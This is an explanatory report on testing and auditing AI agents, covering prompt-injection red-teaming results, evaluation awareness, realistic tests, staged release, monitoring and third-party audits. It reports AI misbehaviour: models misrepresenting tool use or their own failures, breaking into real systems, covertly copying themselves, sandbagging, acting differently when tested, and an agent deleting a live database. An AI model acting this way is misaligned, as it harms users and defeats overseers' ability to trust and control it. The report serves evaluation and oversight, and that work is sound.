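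Anthropic published unusually detailed results in September 2026 for agents that use a web browser. Each model faced 110 scenarios with ten attempts per scenario, first without safeguards and then with "auto mode", which adds detectors for planted instructions and a check on the agent's actions:

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
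|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 | 0 |

The 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were again clustered. They broke ten scenarios, while independent attempts with the same success rate would have broken about 26. Twenty of the 29 came through the older Opus 4.8, which receives requests that Fable 5.1's filters link to cybersecurity. Fable 5.1 passed requests to Opus 4.8 in 11% of attempts, and about 17% of those attempts succeeded, compared with about 1% of the attempts that Fable 5.1 handled alone. A buyer who checked only the main model's robustness would have missed the weakest part of the system.

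Anthropic checked by hand that all the breaches were in low-severity scenarios. But it had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, so the zeros in the last column do not show how auto mode would hold up against an attack designed for it. They also do not cover Fable 5.1's successor, which the company released on 9 November with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

In August 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that no agentic AI system was secure against these attacks (quoted in Willison, 2025). Success rates are far lower now, but some attacks still succeed. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a November 2026 benchmark of long business tasks, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to look for alarming results, but that doesn't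 invalidate the attacks that worked.

### Using AI to attack and judge

Human testers are slow and expensive, so deployers increasingly use AI models to propose attacks, judge the replies and write up the findings. For *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), Park, Barreto and colleagues asked 71 students, most of them new to red-teaming, to find faults in a shopping assistant for 12 minutes without AI help and 12 minutes with it. With AI help, the average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2% and the students tried a wider range of strategies, but 35 of them found no faults in either session.

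Part of the increase may come from how the attacks were judged. Students decided for themselves whether an attack had succeeded, and when they had AI help, they first saw an AI detector's assessment. The detector reported a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, although the students counted only 51 as successful attacks, and some complained that it flagged harmless replies. Yet they kept its category of failure in 264 of the 275 cases and submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. No independent expert checked the verdicts. The study is therefore better evidence that AI helps beginners think of attacks than that it helps them judge the results.

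Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems in online retail. One said of the change in the work, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." The practitioners wanted to know when someone had last updated the testing agent's strategies and whether these reflected current attacks. One worried that generated attacks tend towards the average and miss unusual ones. Some warned that a model used to test another model may share its blind spots, and that companies may adopt testing agents as a first step towards replacing human testers.

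The practitioners also wanted to replay a successful attack after a repair, as part of a cycle of testing, fixing and rerunning. Replaying an attack requires a full record of it and of the versions of both agents. Otherwise, a fall in the number of breaches could mean that the shopping assistant had improved or that the testing agent had got worse. Four people from one industry can't represent the whole field, but their requests are easy to meet.

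A deployer can check a testing agent much as it would check human reviewers. It can plant known weaknesses in a copy of the refund agent and count how many the testing agent finds. If the testing agent misses half of them, a clean report from it is very weak evidence that the refund agent is secure. The deployer can also have a person read a random sample of the exchanges that the AI judge labeled harmless.

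### Clean results and narrow permissions

Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test auto mode in Claude Code, its coding agent. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for auto mode, which succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample (Heaton, 2026, *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*). Both results can be right, because the firm's 720 runs covered only the attacks it had thought of.

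If an exercise finds no successful attack, a deployer can conclude that these testers, with this access and this number of attempts, did not break this version of the agent. The result is stronger evidence of security if the testers were skilled, knew the system and adapted to its defences. It also suggests that the easiest attacks no longer work, and it can be used to compare two products tested under the same conditions. But it does not give the probability of a breach next year, because attackers learn. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* likewise argues that benchmarks have to keep changing as attackers develop new methods.

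Permissions limit the damage even if the test score is wrong. If an attacker gained complete control of the refund agent, the order and payment systems would still enforce their limits. The attacker could obtain undeserved refunds, or use up the daily ceiling so that honest customers have to wait. The retailer would lose at most 5,000 dollars a day in refunds, whether the red team had succeeded in 0.1% of its attempts or 10%. OpenAI's March 2026 guidance, as the security vendor Penligent summarises it, is also to design the system so that a successful manipulation can do only limited harm.

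Narrow permissions help least when the harmful action is part of the agent's job. In one scenario from the later Gray Swan competition, the attacker tried to make an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The owner cannot simply remove the assistant's permission to mark messages as read, because it needs that permission to sort email. The owner could instead have ordinary software list every message the assistant has marked, so the user has a chance to notice the deadline in time.

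## Why an agent that passes may still fail in use

The refund agent has passed its ordinary cases and withstood the red team, but only in a sandbox and on cases other people chose. Predictive validity is the extent to which such results predict what the agent will do in use. It is high if three conditions hold, all of which often fail: real cases resemble the test cases, the agent and its surroundings stay the same after the test, and the agent behaves the same whether or not it is being tested.

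### Equal scores, unequal work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top. Epoch also gave these two and four other models tasks from its own work, and people graded the output by the standard Epoch expects of its employees. None of the six met it, as Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, a large difference that a buyer relying on the index would have missed.

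An earlier round, in October, covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The score is the percentage of the requirements for an employee's work that a model's output meets. At 100%, Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts that as a failed task, because a person still has to find and fix every mistake.

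Few benchmarks could detect some of the mistakes. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. In a benchmark, someone else has usually chosen the set-up, so the agent has no chance to get it wrong.

The index had been a better guide in October. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, and the two did equally well on Epoch's tasks. Even then, Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, by 167 to 164. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on the index but got the same 65% on Epoch's tasks, although the two rounds may not be exactly comparable. A few tasks from one research group don't show which model handles a retailer's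 refunds better, but they are a good reason for the retailer to try the leading candidates on its own cases.

Agents do worse on freelance work. For the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare agents' output on real projects with what a paid professional delivered. Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best agent reached 2.5% when the index first came out, so these figures go out of date quickly. The projects also include video and 3D design, which few business agents do.

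### Customers who change what they ask for

A test on the deployer's own cases can go out of date without any change in the agent. Overall reliability is the sum, over all types of request, of each type's share multiplied by the agent's success rate on it. Suppose the refund agent succeeds on 99% of simple requests and 80% of complicated ones, and that 90% of requests are simple:

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 97.1%

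If the share of complicated requests rises to 30% after a bad product launch, reliability falls to 93.3%. The failure rate more than doubles, from 2.9% to 6.7%, even though the agent itself hasn't changed.

The retailer drew its test cases from last year's chats, when customers were writing to staff. People may write differently to a machine, or try claims they would be embarrassed to put to a person. If the agent answers quickly, customers will also bring it warranty claims and delivery complaints that nobody tested. The retailer can limit the risk from untested kinds of request by having separate software recognise them and pass them to staff. It should also keep a success rate for each type of request, so it can recalculate the overall rate when the mix of requests changes.

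### Other agents and unannounced updates

Some of those customers will send their own agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts such encounters by who can set the rules. One organisation may control every agent involved, several may share a platform with agreed rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. The deployer can fix less by itself in each successive case, and some failures come from the interaction between agents, so no single organisation's controls can address them.

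The retailer can test its refund agent with its own fraud agent, because it controls both, but it can't test it with every shopping assistant its customers might use. One assistant might reword a refused claim 40 times, and thousands of copies might learn the same successful wording. Each conversation could look normal to a grader that reads one trajectory at a time. Tests with simulated customers who arrive one at a time would never reveal this, though the daily ceiling on refunds would still limit the loss. Reid and colleagues offer a way to analyse such failures but don't measure how often they happen, and they acknowledge gaps in the evidence. The agents that shared their discoveries on a message board at OpenAI are a well-documented example, but they were running in tests.

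The agent itself can change too, when a supplier updates the model or an engineer alters a tool. If quality then shifts, finding the cause can be difficult. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) tracks the quality of an agent that conducts interviews, using human reviewers' scores, adjusted for each reviewer's strictness. The largest shift in quality, 0.34 standard deviations, appeared on 1 June 2026, seven weeks after the last recorded release to the live system. The change log was not enough to determine whether the April release had taken time to show its full effect, an unrecorded change had reached the live system, or the agent had been interviewing different people.

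A fixed set of cases would have helped. If the retailer reruns the same 200 cases every week and the results change by more than chance explains, something in the agent or its test set-up has changed. If only the live results change, the cause is more likely to be the customers, the reviewers or a live system. The fixed cases run against a dummy payment service, so they can't reveal a fault in the real one. The retailer also needs a few harmless live checks, such as looking up an order on an account it owns.

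### When a model recognises the test

The third condition fails when a model works out that it is probably being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) credits the term to Needham and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts that resembled real use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

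Evaluation awareness weakens evidence about conduct more than evidence about skill. A model that recognises a programming test still has to write a program that works, so a pass remains good evidence that it can. Staying out of another customer's record takes no skill, and an agent that does so in a test may not do so at work. A model could also deliberately underperform on a skill test, which would lead a buyer to underestimate it. That error is more serious for a laboratory checking a model for dangerous skills.

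Bad behavior in a test can also be a poor guide to how an agent will behave in use. An agent that mistakes a real website for part of a simulation may do things there that it would otherwise avoid. This is one possible explanation for why some Claude models broke into real systems after testers told them they were in a simulation.

Telling an agent that its work is real does not solve the problem of agents behaving differently when they suspect a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers built to study this effect, with a telltale marker in its output. The marker became more common when the instructions described the situation as an evaluation, and almost disappeared when they said it was not one. Saying that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation.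 Because the model was built for this research, the size of the effect does not carry over to commercial agents. But the problem already affects evaluations in practice. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model too often said it was in a test.

### Making tests more realistic

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute tried to remove clues that an agent is being tested. The institute started with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model plays the user and makes up the tools' replies. Petri's tests often included suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results, so the institute recorded the requests that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code sends and built a test set-up that copied its tools and the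 way it manages information.

Researchers showed models pairs of coding sessions, one from an institute's real work and one from a new simulated set-up on similar tasks, and asked which was the test. Most models did no better than guessing, and the best was right 62% of the time. But every model they asked picked out the test more easily when the simulated task included a chance to sabotage AI safety research, because the task was unusual even though the surroundings were realistic.

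Souly and colleagues argue that this second kind of clue does less damage to a test if the same tasks also come up in real use, because the model would then suspect a test in real use too. Businesses deploying agents can make realistic tests more easily than AI laboratories can. Most of the refund agent's possible failures happen on ordinary requests, which are easier to simulate convincingly than a powerful password lying in an unrelated file. The researchers confirmed no sabotage by the four models in the study, but they warn that a model might attempt it only when highly confident of not getting caught.

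At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues built tests from real usage in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. To measure awareness of being tested, they asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to classify GPT-5.2's trajectories as tests or real use. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of conventional test runs as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. On this and two other measures of awareness, the rates for the rebuilt conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

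Many of the clues that a task was a test were simple, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". A retailer testing an agent can easily leave similar clues by naming the simulated customers "Test User" or numbering their orders from 1 to 200.

Agents are harder to test this way because their tools depend on files and databases that have since changed, and giving an untested agent access to the live ones risks the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' replies, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When the imitator had no extra help, a model trying to pick out the real session was wrong 11.6% of the time. The error rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the imitator also had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past replies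 and read-only network access. Deployers can therefore build much better tests later if they save their tools' replies now.

### Did the forecasts come true?

A realistic test is useful only if its forecasts are accurate, and very few published studies check this. The most detailed, by Williams and colleagues, covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the team settled on its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use, before looking at the outcomes, but it made the other forecasts in retrospect. The same grader judged both the simulated and the real replies.

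| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Did the forecast get the direction right when a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common? | 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's set of hard prompts on the same behaviours; 84% across all tracked behaviours |
| Did it estimate GPT-5.4's rates better than the hard prompts did? | For six of the nine behaviours where the team could compare them |
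| Did it beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would behave like the previous model? | For 11 of 20 behaviours, and not overall; for eight of the 11 that changed at least 1.5-fold |
| How large was the worst error for GPT-5.4? | 21-fold: a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000, against 35.2 in use |

Tests that consist mainly of past failures may be poor predictors of how behavior will change. OpenAI chose the hard prompts because earlier models had misbehaved on them, and these prompts predicted the direction of change correctly only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Such tests are still useful for checking that an old fault has not returned.

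The new method does less well in the third row. Many behaviours hardly changed between models, and for these, assuming no change was often a better forecast than the simulation. The simulation was more useful when a behaviour did change, but nobody knows in advance when that will happen.

The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The main cause was a mismatch between the simulated and real environments, not a change in what users asked. If the two environments had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This suggests that deployers should make their copies of tools and live systems accurate before collecting thousands more cases.

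OpenAI used its own models, data and graders, and the forecasts cover one reply at a time in a chat product. The data exclude business accounts and conversations with attached files. For the coding agent, the main results are forecasts for GPT-5.5, not a comparison with its later behaviour. So there is good evidence that tests built from real usage can predict common faults in chat, but much less evidence that they can predict what a business agent will do over 50 steps.

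A deployer with no usage data of its own can still learn something from other people's. Forecasts based on public conversations from 2023 and 2024 were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The public-data forecasts were right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time.

### Releasing the agent in stages

The main reply to all these problems is staged release: giving an agent users, permissions or independence in steps, each conditional on results so far. For a retailer with 50,000 refund requests a year, the stages might look like this:

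| Stage | What the agent does | What the retailer can learn | Harm still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running beside staff | Receives real requests and records what it would do, while staff serve the customers | How it handles the current mix of requests, and where it disagrees with staff | Personal data leaks through logs or a supplier; a connection that should be closed is open |
| A small share | Handles 5% of requests; refunds wait 24 hours so that staff can cancel them | How customers respond to it, and whether the live systems behave like the copies | A leaked address or false promise, in about seven conversations a day |
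| Wider permissions | Handles half of requests; small refunds go out at once and larger ones still wait | Less common failures, and whether reviewers can keep up | Wrong payments that the retailer may not recover |
| Full use | Handles all requests within the limits in the test plan | Slow changes in customers, suppliers and attacks | Up to 5,000 dollars a day in refunds, plus any harm the limits do not cover |

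The first stage is fast, since about 137 requests arrive each day and the agent can process them all. But it has the same weakness as OpenAI's simulation. Once a member of staff replies differently from the agent, the customer responds to the staff member, and nobody learns how the agent's conversation would have gone. Staff also make mistakes, so someone has to decide who was right in each disagreement.

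The second stage is slower because the agent handles only 5% of requests, or about 48 a week. At that rate, it takes more than six weeks to reach the 299 cases without an error that support a claim of 99% reliability. A shop with 20 requests a week would see one case a week at this stage and learn almost nothing. It would do better to have the agent draft every refund and a person approve each one.

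The retailer can reverse a payment during the 24-hour wait, but it cannot take back a message the customer has already read. The retailer could therefore begin with fixed replies for sensitive subjects, and let the agent write freely about them only after the agent has done well elsewhere.

The retailer should write stop conditions for each stage before it begins. It could stop the agent immediately after one confirmed critical failure, or after three serious failures in the first 100 requests. If the true rate of serious failures is 5%, the second rule will stop the agent about 88% of the time. If the rate is 1%, it will do so about 8% of the time, which is an acceptable level of false alarms. A named person must be able to stop the agent without calling a meeting. The retailer must also keep enough trained staff to take over the agent's work, because it can't realistically stop the agent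 if it has already dismissed its refund team.

The UK AI Security Institute applied a similar rule to its own testing, but set its conditions only after harm had occurred. When agents acted against real people during a cybersecurity test, the institute paused its highest-risk tests of this kind. It said that before resuming them it would tighten internet access, monitor runs as they happen and reassess how it designs the tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had made these changes by 1 October and could resume most of its evaluations.

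### How far monitoring can replace testing

If tests predict so imperfectly, a deployer might reasonably test less before release and monitor the agent more closely afterwards. Real use involves the actual mix of cases, the current version of every tool, and real customers instead of simulated ones. OpenAI's results partly support this view, since its tests predicted better the closer they came to real usage.

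Monitoring can also miss failures, partly because of what companies choose to measure. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) answers the objection that companies already evaluate live systems by collecting usage data and comparing versions on different groups of users. Clicks, retention and completed tasks show whether a system serves the deployer's goals, but not whether users can check its work or have to repair its mistakes. If the refund agent wrongly refuses a customer who then gives up, the dashboard shows a closed case. Someone has to grade a random sample of live conversations to find such failures.

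Monitoring software that reads an agent's actions and reasoning is also new. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor leading models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

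The strongest objection concerns failures that a business cannot allow even once. Monitoring usually reveals a new kind of failure after it has happened, which was too late at PocketOS. Tests can also miss rare failures, so the deployer has to prevent the unacceptable ones with hard limits on the agent and test those limits directly.

Less testing is therefore reasonable for failures that are frequent, minor and reversible. The retailer could stop refining the agent's explanations in the sandbox after a few hundred cases, then learn what else needs fixing by releasing it to a small share of real customers. Before releasing it to any customers, however, the retailer should check that the order system prevents one customer from seeing another's address.

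## How an independent audit works, and when it can be trusted

The retailer now has test results, permission checks and a plan for releasing its refund agent in stages, but outsiders have only its word for them. Suppose the bank that processes its payments asks for an independent audit before it lets the agent send refunds. How much the bank learns will depend on what the auditor examines and whether the auditor is free to report bad news.

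### An audit of the refund agent, in order

The work begins with criteria that an auditor can check against evidence, such as "No order receives more than 200 dollars in automatic refunds". The retailer's test plan already contains most of these criteria, but the bank should read them before the audit starts, because a company that writes its own criteria can leave out the ones it would fail.

The scope then sets which version of the agent, which period and which systems the auditor will examine. Here it might cover the version in use since September, three months of live requests, and the order and payment systems. If the scope leaves out the retailer's fraud agent, the auditor should say so at the start of the report. Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells audits, warns in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that customers can mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement.

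The auditor needs read-only accounts in both systems, the agent's instructions and permissions, the saved trajectories, a copy of the sandbox, and the right to question staff without a manager present. Screenshots from the retailer are a poor substitute because they show only what the retailer chose to include.

Evidence is better when it is harder to tamper with, so the bank's payment records are better than the retailer's, and both are better than the agent's account of what it did. Even a record that nobody has altered may be incomplete. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) relays figures from a company that monitors public web addresses. The company excluded 82 addresses because its readings might have been partial, and 74 of those readings had stopped at exactly the software's size limit. An export of refund records that stops at row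 10,000 has the same fault, so the auditor should compare the number of rows with the bank's count before testing anything.

The auditor can check every refund against the 200-dollar limit with a single database query, so no sample is needed. Deciding whether a refusal was fair takes judgement, so the auditor reads a random sample of refusals. If all 59 refusals in a random sample were fair, the auditor can be 95% confident that at least 95% of all refusals were. The auditor also reruns some of the retailer's tests and adds cases the team has never seen.

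Suppose the query finds 14 orders with more than 200 dollars in refunds. In each case, the customer had paid partly by gift card, and the software counted the two payment methods against separate limits. A useful finding includes the criterion, the evidence, the cause and the harm, so an engineer can act on it and the bank can judge how serious it is.

The retailer sees a draft and can correct factual errors, for instance by showing that staff approved two of the 14 refunds by hand. It should have no say over the conclusion. After the engineers repair the limit, the auditor tests the repair, but the finding stays in the report because the limit failed during the period.

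The auditor then signs an opinion. Accountants use four kinds, which carry over to agents fairly well:

| Opinion | Meaning | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The system met the criteria in all important respects | Every limit held, and the sampled refusals were right |
| Qualified | It met them with a stated exception | The limit failed on orders paid partly by gift card |
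| Adverse | It did not meet them | The agent could read any customer's records |
| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence to decide | The retailer had deleted the trajectories of failed runs |

A qualified opinion means the auditor has reservations. An unqualified opinion means the auditor has none, but it covers only a period that has ended. If the vendor replaces the agent's underlying model a week later, the opinion doesn't cover the agent the bank is now using.

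### Management, controls and behaviour

Companies often answer questions about an agent with a certificate or report that covers something else, most commonly an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, the company writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and reviews its own performance. It also considers a list of 38 controls and justifies any that it leaves out. A certification body reads the documents and then checks whether staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the certification bodies, including on impartiality.

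SOC 2 comes from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. In a SOC 2 examination, a company's management describes a system and the controls that protect it, and an accounting firm gives an opinion on them. Every examination covers security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report is much better evidence because the accountants also test whether the controls worked over a period, often six or 12 months.

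PocketOS, the company whose coding agent deleted its live database, shows how these audits differ from a test of behaviour. An ISO auditor might have asked whether anyone had assessed the risks of coding agents. A SOC 2 auditor might have checked whether staff regularly reviewed access tokens, and could have found the one with excessive permissions. Neither would normally have given the agent a broken credential to see whether it would look for another. A test of the agent would have done that, but it would not have revealed whether PocketOS had a routine to stop staff from leaving a new token unsecured the next day.

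| Examination | Main question | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Does the organisation have a working system for managing AI? | How often a particular agent fails, or whether anyone has tested it well |
| SOC 2, Type 2 | Did the stated controls work during the period? | How the agent uses the access it legitimately has, unless a control covers that |
| Audit of behaviour | What did this version do on these cases and attacks? | Whether the company will notice and handle the next failure, or how a later version will behave |

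A bank worried about wrong refunds needs the third. Of the other two, the SOC 2 report would be more informative, because the accountant tests the payment limit over six months, and that limit directly caps the loss.

### AIUC-1 and its pairing with SOC 2

AIUC-1 is an attempt to cover all three in one standard for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that set out to insure businesses against failures of AI agents, wrote it because an insurer needs a way to tell good risks from bad ones.

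The standard groups its requirements under data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Some requirements are for documents, such as a plan for what to do after a harmful failure. Others are for technical safeguards, such as limits on the tools an agent can use. Outside specialists must also test the safeguards by attacking the agent and looking for harmful replies, invented facts and unsafe tool calls.

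For the refund agent, the auditor would ask for the name of the agent's owner, inspect the software that enforces the 200-dollar limit, and get results from testers who had tried to talk the agent into exceeding it. The standard's main strength is that it combines these checks. A company with an excellent policy on tool use could still fail, because the testers' results would show what the agent did with its tools.

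Certification lasts a year, and the outside tests recur every quarter. A vendor could still change the model the day after a test, so the retailer would also have to rerun its own cases after every update. AIUC revises the standard regularly, so buyers need to know which version an auditor used.

In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that they call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). According to Desai, it pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, including the quarterly retesting. The two complement each other because red-teamers can show that an agent resists manipulation when they test it, but not that a control, such as a review of its permissions, operated consistently over the previous six months. Accountants are good at establishing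 that, though they have no particular skill at attacking a language model.

The weak point is oversight of the auditors. A national accreditation body can inspect the firms that issue ISO certificates, and accounting firms that sign SOC 2 reports need a licence and undergo peer review. But AIUC itself approves the firms that audit against AIUC-1, so one company writes the standard, chooses who may apply it and does business with those who pass.

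AIUC's insurance business could make it stricter or more lenient, depending on who pays the claims. An insurer that bears the losses has a stronger reason to reject bad agents than an auditor who collects a fee either way. A company that earns commission on policies backed by other insurers benefits from every extra certificate, at least until those insurers see the claims. Buyers should therefore ask AIUC how much of each loss it would bear itself. Published failure rates for certified and uncertified agents would be even better evidence.

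### How much the auditor gets to see

An outside auditor with access only to the chat window can send the refund agent requests and read its replies. With the logs, the auditor can also see forbidden actions that the agent attempted and the order system blocked. With the permission lists, the auditor can find dangerous access that the agent has not yet used. With accounts like those of the retailer's staff, the auditor can look for material that the retailer overlooked or chose not to hand over.

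Outside testers also need enough time to use their access. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists how long AI developers have given them. It quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. METR, a non-profit evaluator, received access to GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before release. That was apparently the longest documented period for any recent model at the time.

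The hardest case is a model that a developer uses internally and has not released, because outsiders cannot even reach the chat window. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* summarises a proposal from October 2026 for assessing such models. It has three parts:

- **Alignment:** METR would analyse a developer's internal incidents, and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misconduct.
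- **Control:** It would analyse whether internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
- **Research speed:** It would analyse how much AI is accelerating the growth of the developer's own AI capabilities.

None of this is possible with access to the model alone, because the company holds the incident records, details of training and data on the pace of research. The question about training also applies to ordinary agents. If the retailer rewrites the refund agent's instructions after a failure and the tests no longer show the failure, an auditor should find out whether the agent has stopped trying to get round the limit or has only stopped mentioning it in its logged reasoning.

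Developers have begun to give outside evaluators more access. Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six people, with company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the AI commentator Mowshowitz welcomes the four as credible partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

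Giving an auditor more access also gives attackers another way to reach a company's data. METR's *Updates* record two security incidents at METR in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A company that gives an auditor its customers' trajectories should ask how the auditor will protect that data.

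### What METR saw, and what it could publish

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models with METR, including the models' raw reasoning. METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start running copies of themselves without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not have made such an operation very hard to stop.

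The October review of Anthropic's assessment of misaligned behaviour, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was much more limited and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed in November and drew on far more internal data.

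| Work | What METR saw | What the companies could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, February–March | Internal models and non-public information on capabilities, use and monitoring | Withdraw silently; redact their own non-public information; not veto the public report | Redactions removed some supporting detail, none of it important to the conclusions except where METR noted this |
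| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions; small changes to wording and method |
| Research-speed assessment, November | A private risk report and extensive other internal data | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

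Anthropic redacted the most evidence from the review in which METR had the deepest access, and nothing from the one in which METR had the least to read. This is roughly what one would expect, since a reviewer who sees little can reveal few secrets. An absence of redactions is therefore not a sign of openness. In November, METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and outline the missing evidence. Anthropic said it made the cuts to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

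Private access changed what the public learned, because it allowed METR to make a correction that no outsider could have made from the public report. In that report, published in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

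An earlier review shows why a verdict can mislead when it is reported without its reasons. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. But METR judged the case in Anthropic's own report inadequate, and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It changed its mind because of its own later tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also lists what the reviewers had received, including five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions.

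These are expert reviews, and they lack the settled criteria that an audit needs. An accountant can check a company's books against rules that other people wrote, but there are no settled rules for judging whether a developer might lose control of its models. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing personally, argues that developers rarely make standard claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that talk of "auditing" them is premature given the state of the science. Cotra wants companies to publish more of the evidence so that many researchers can argue over it. The November redactions suggest that companies are unlikely to publish the most commercially valuable data. The refund agent is much easier to audit, because "no more than 200 dollars an order" is a good criterion.

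### Grading independence

Under the White House accord of September 2026, AI companies promised to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai objects that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so a company could keep its promise with either a thorough investigation or a friendly conversation. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, and points out that a firm that helped design a company's controls should not assess them. Desai has a commercial interest in stricter rules, which would bring Schellman business and shut out cheaper competitors. The objection is still right, and Desai also warns against making audits too expensive for small developers.

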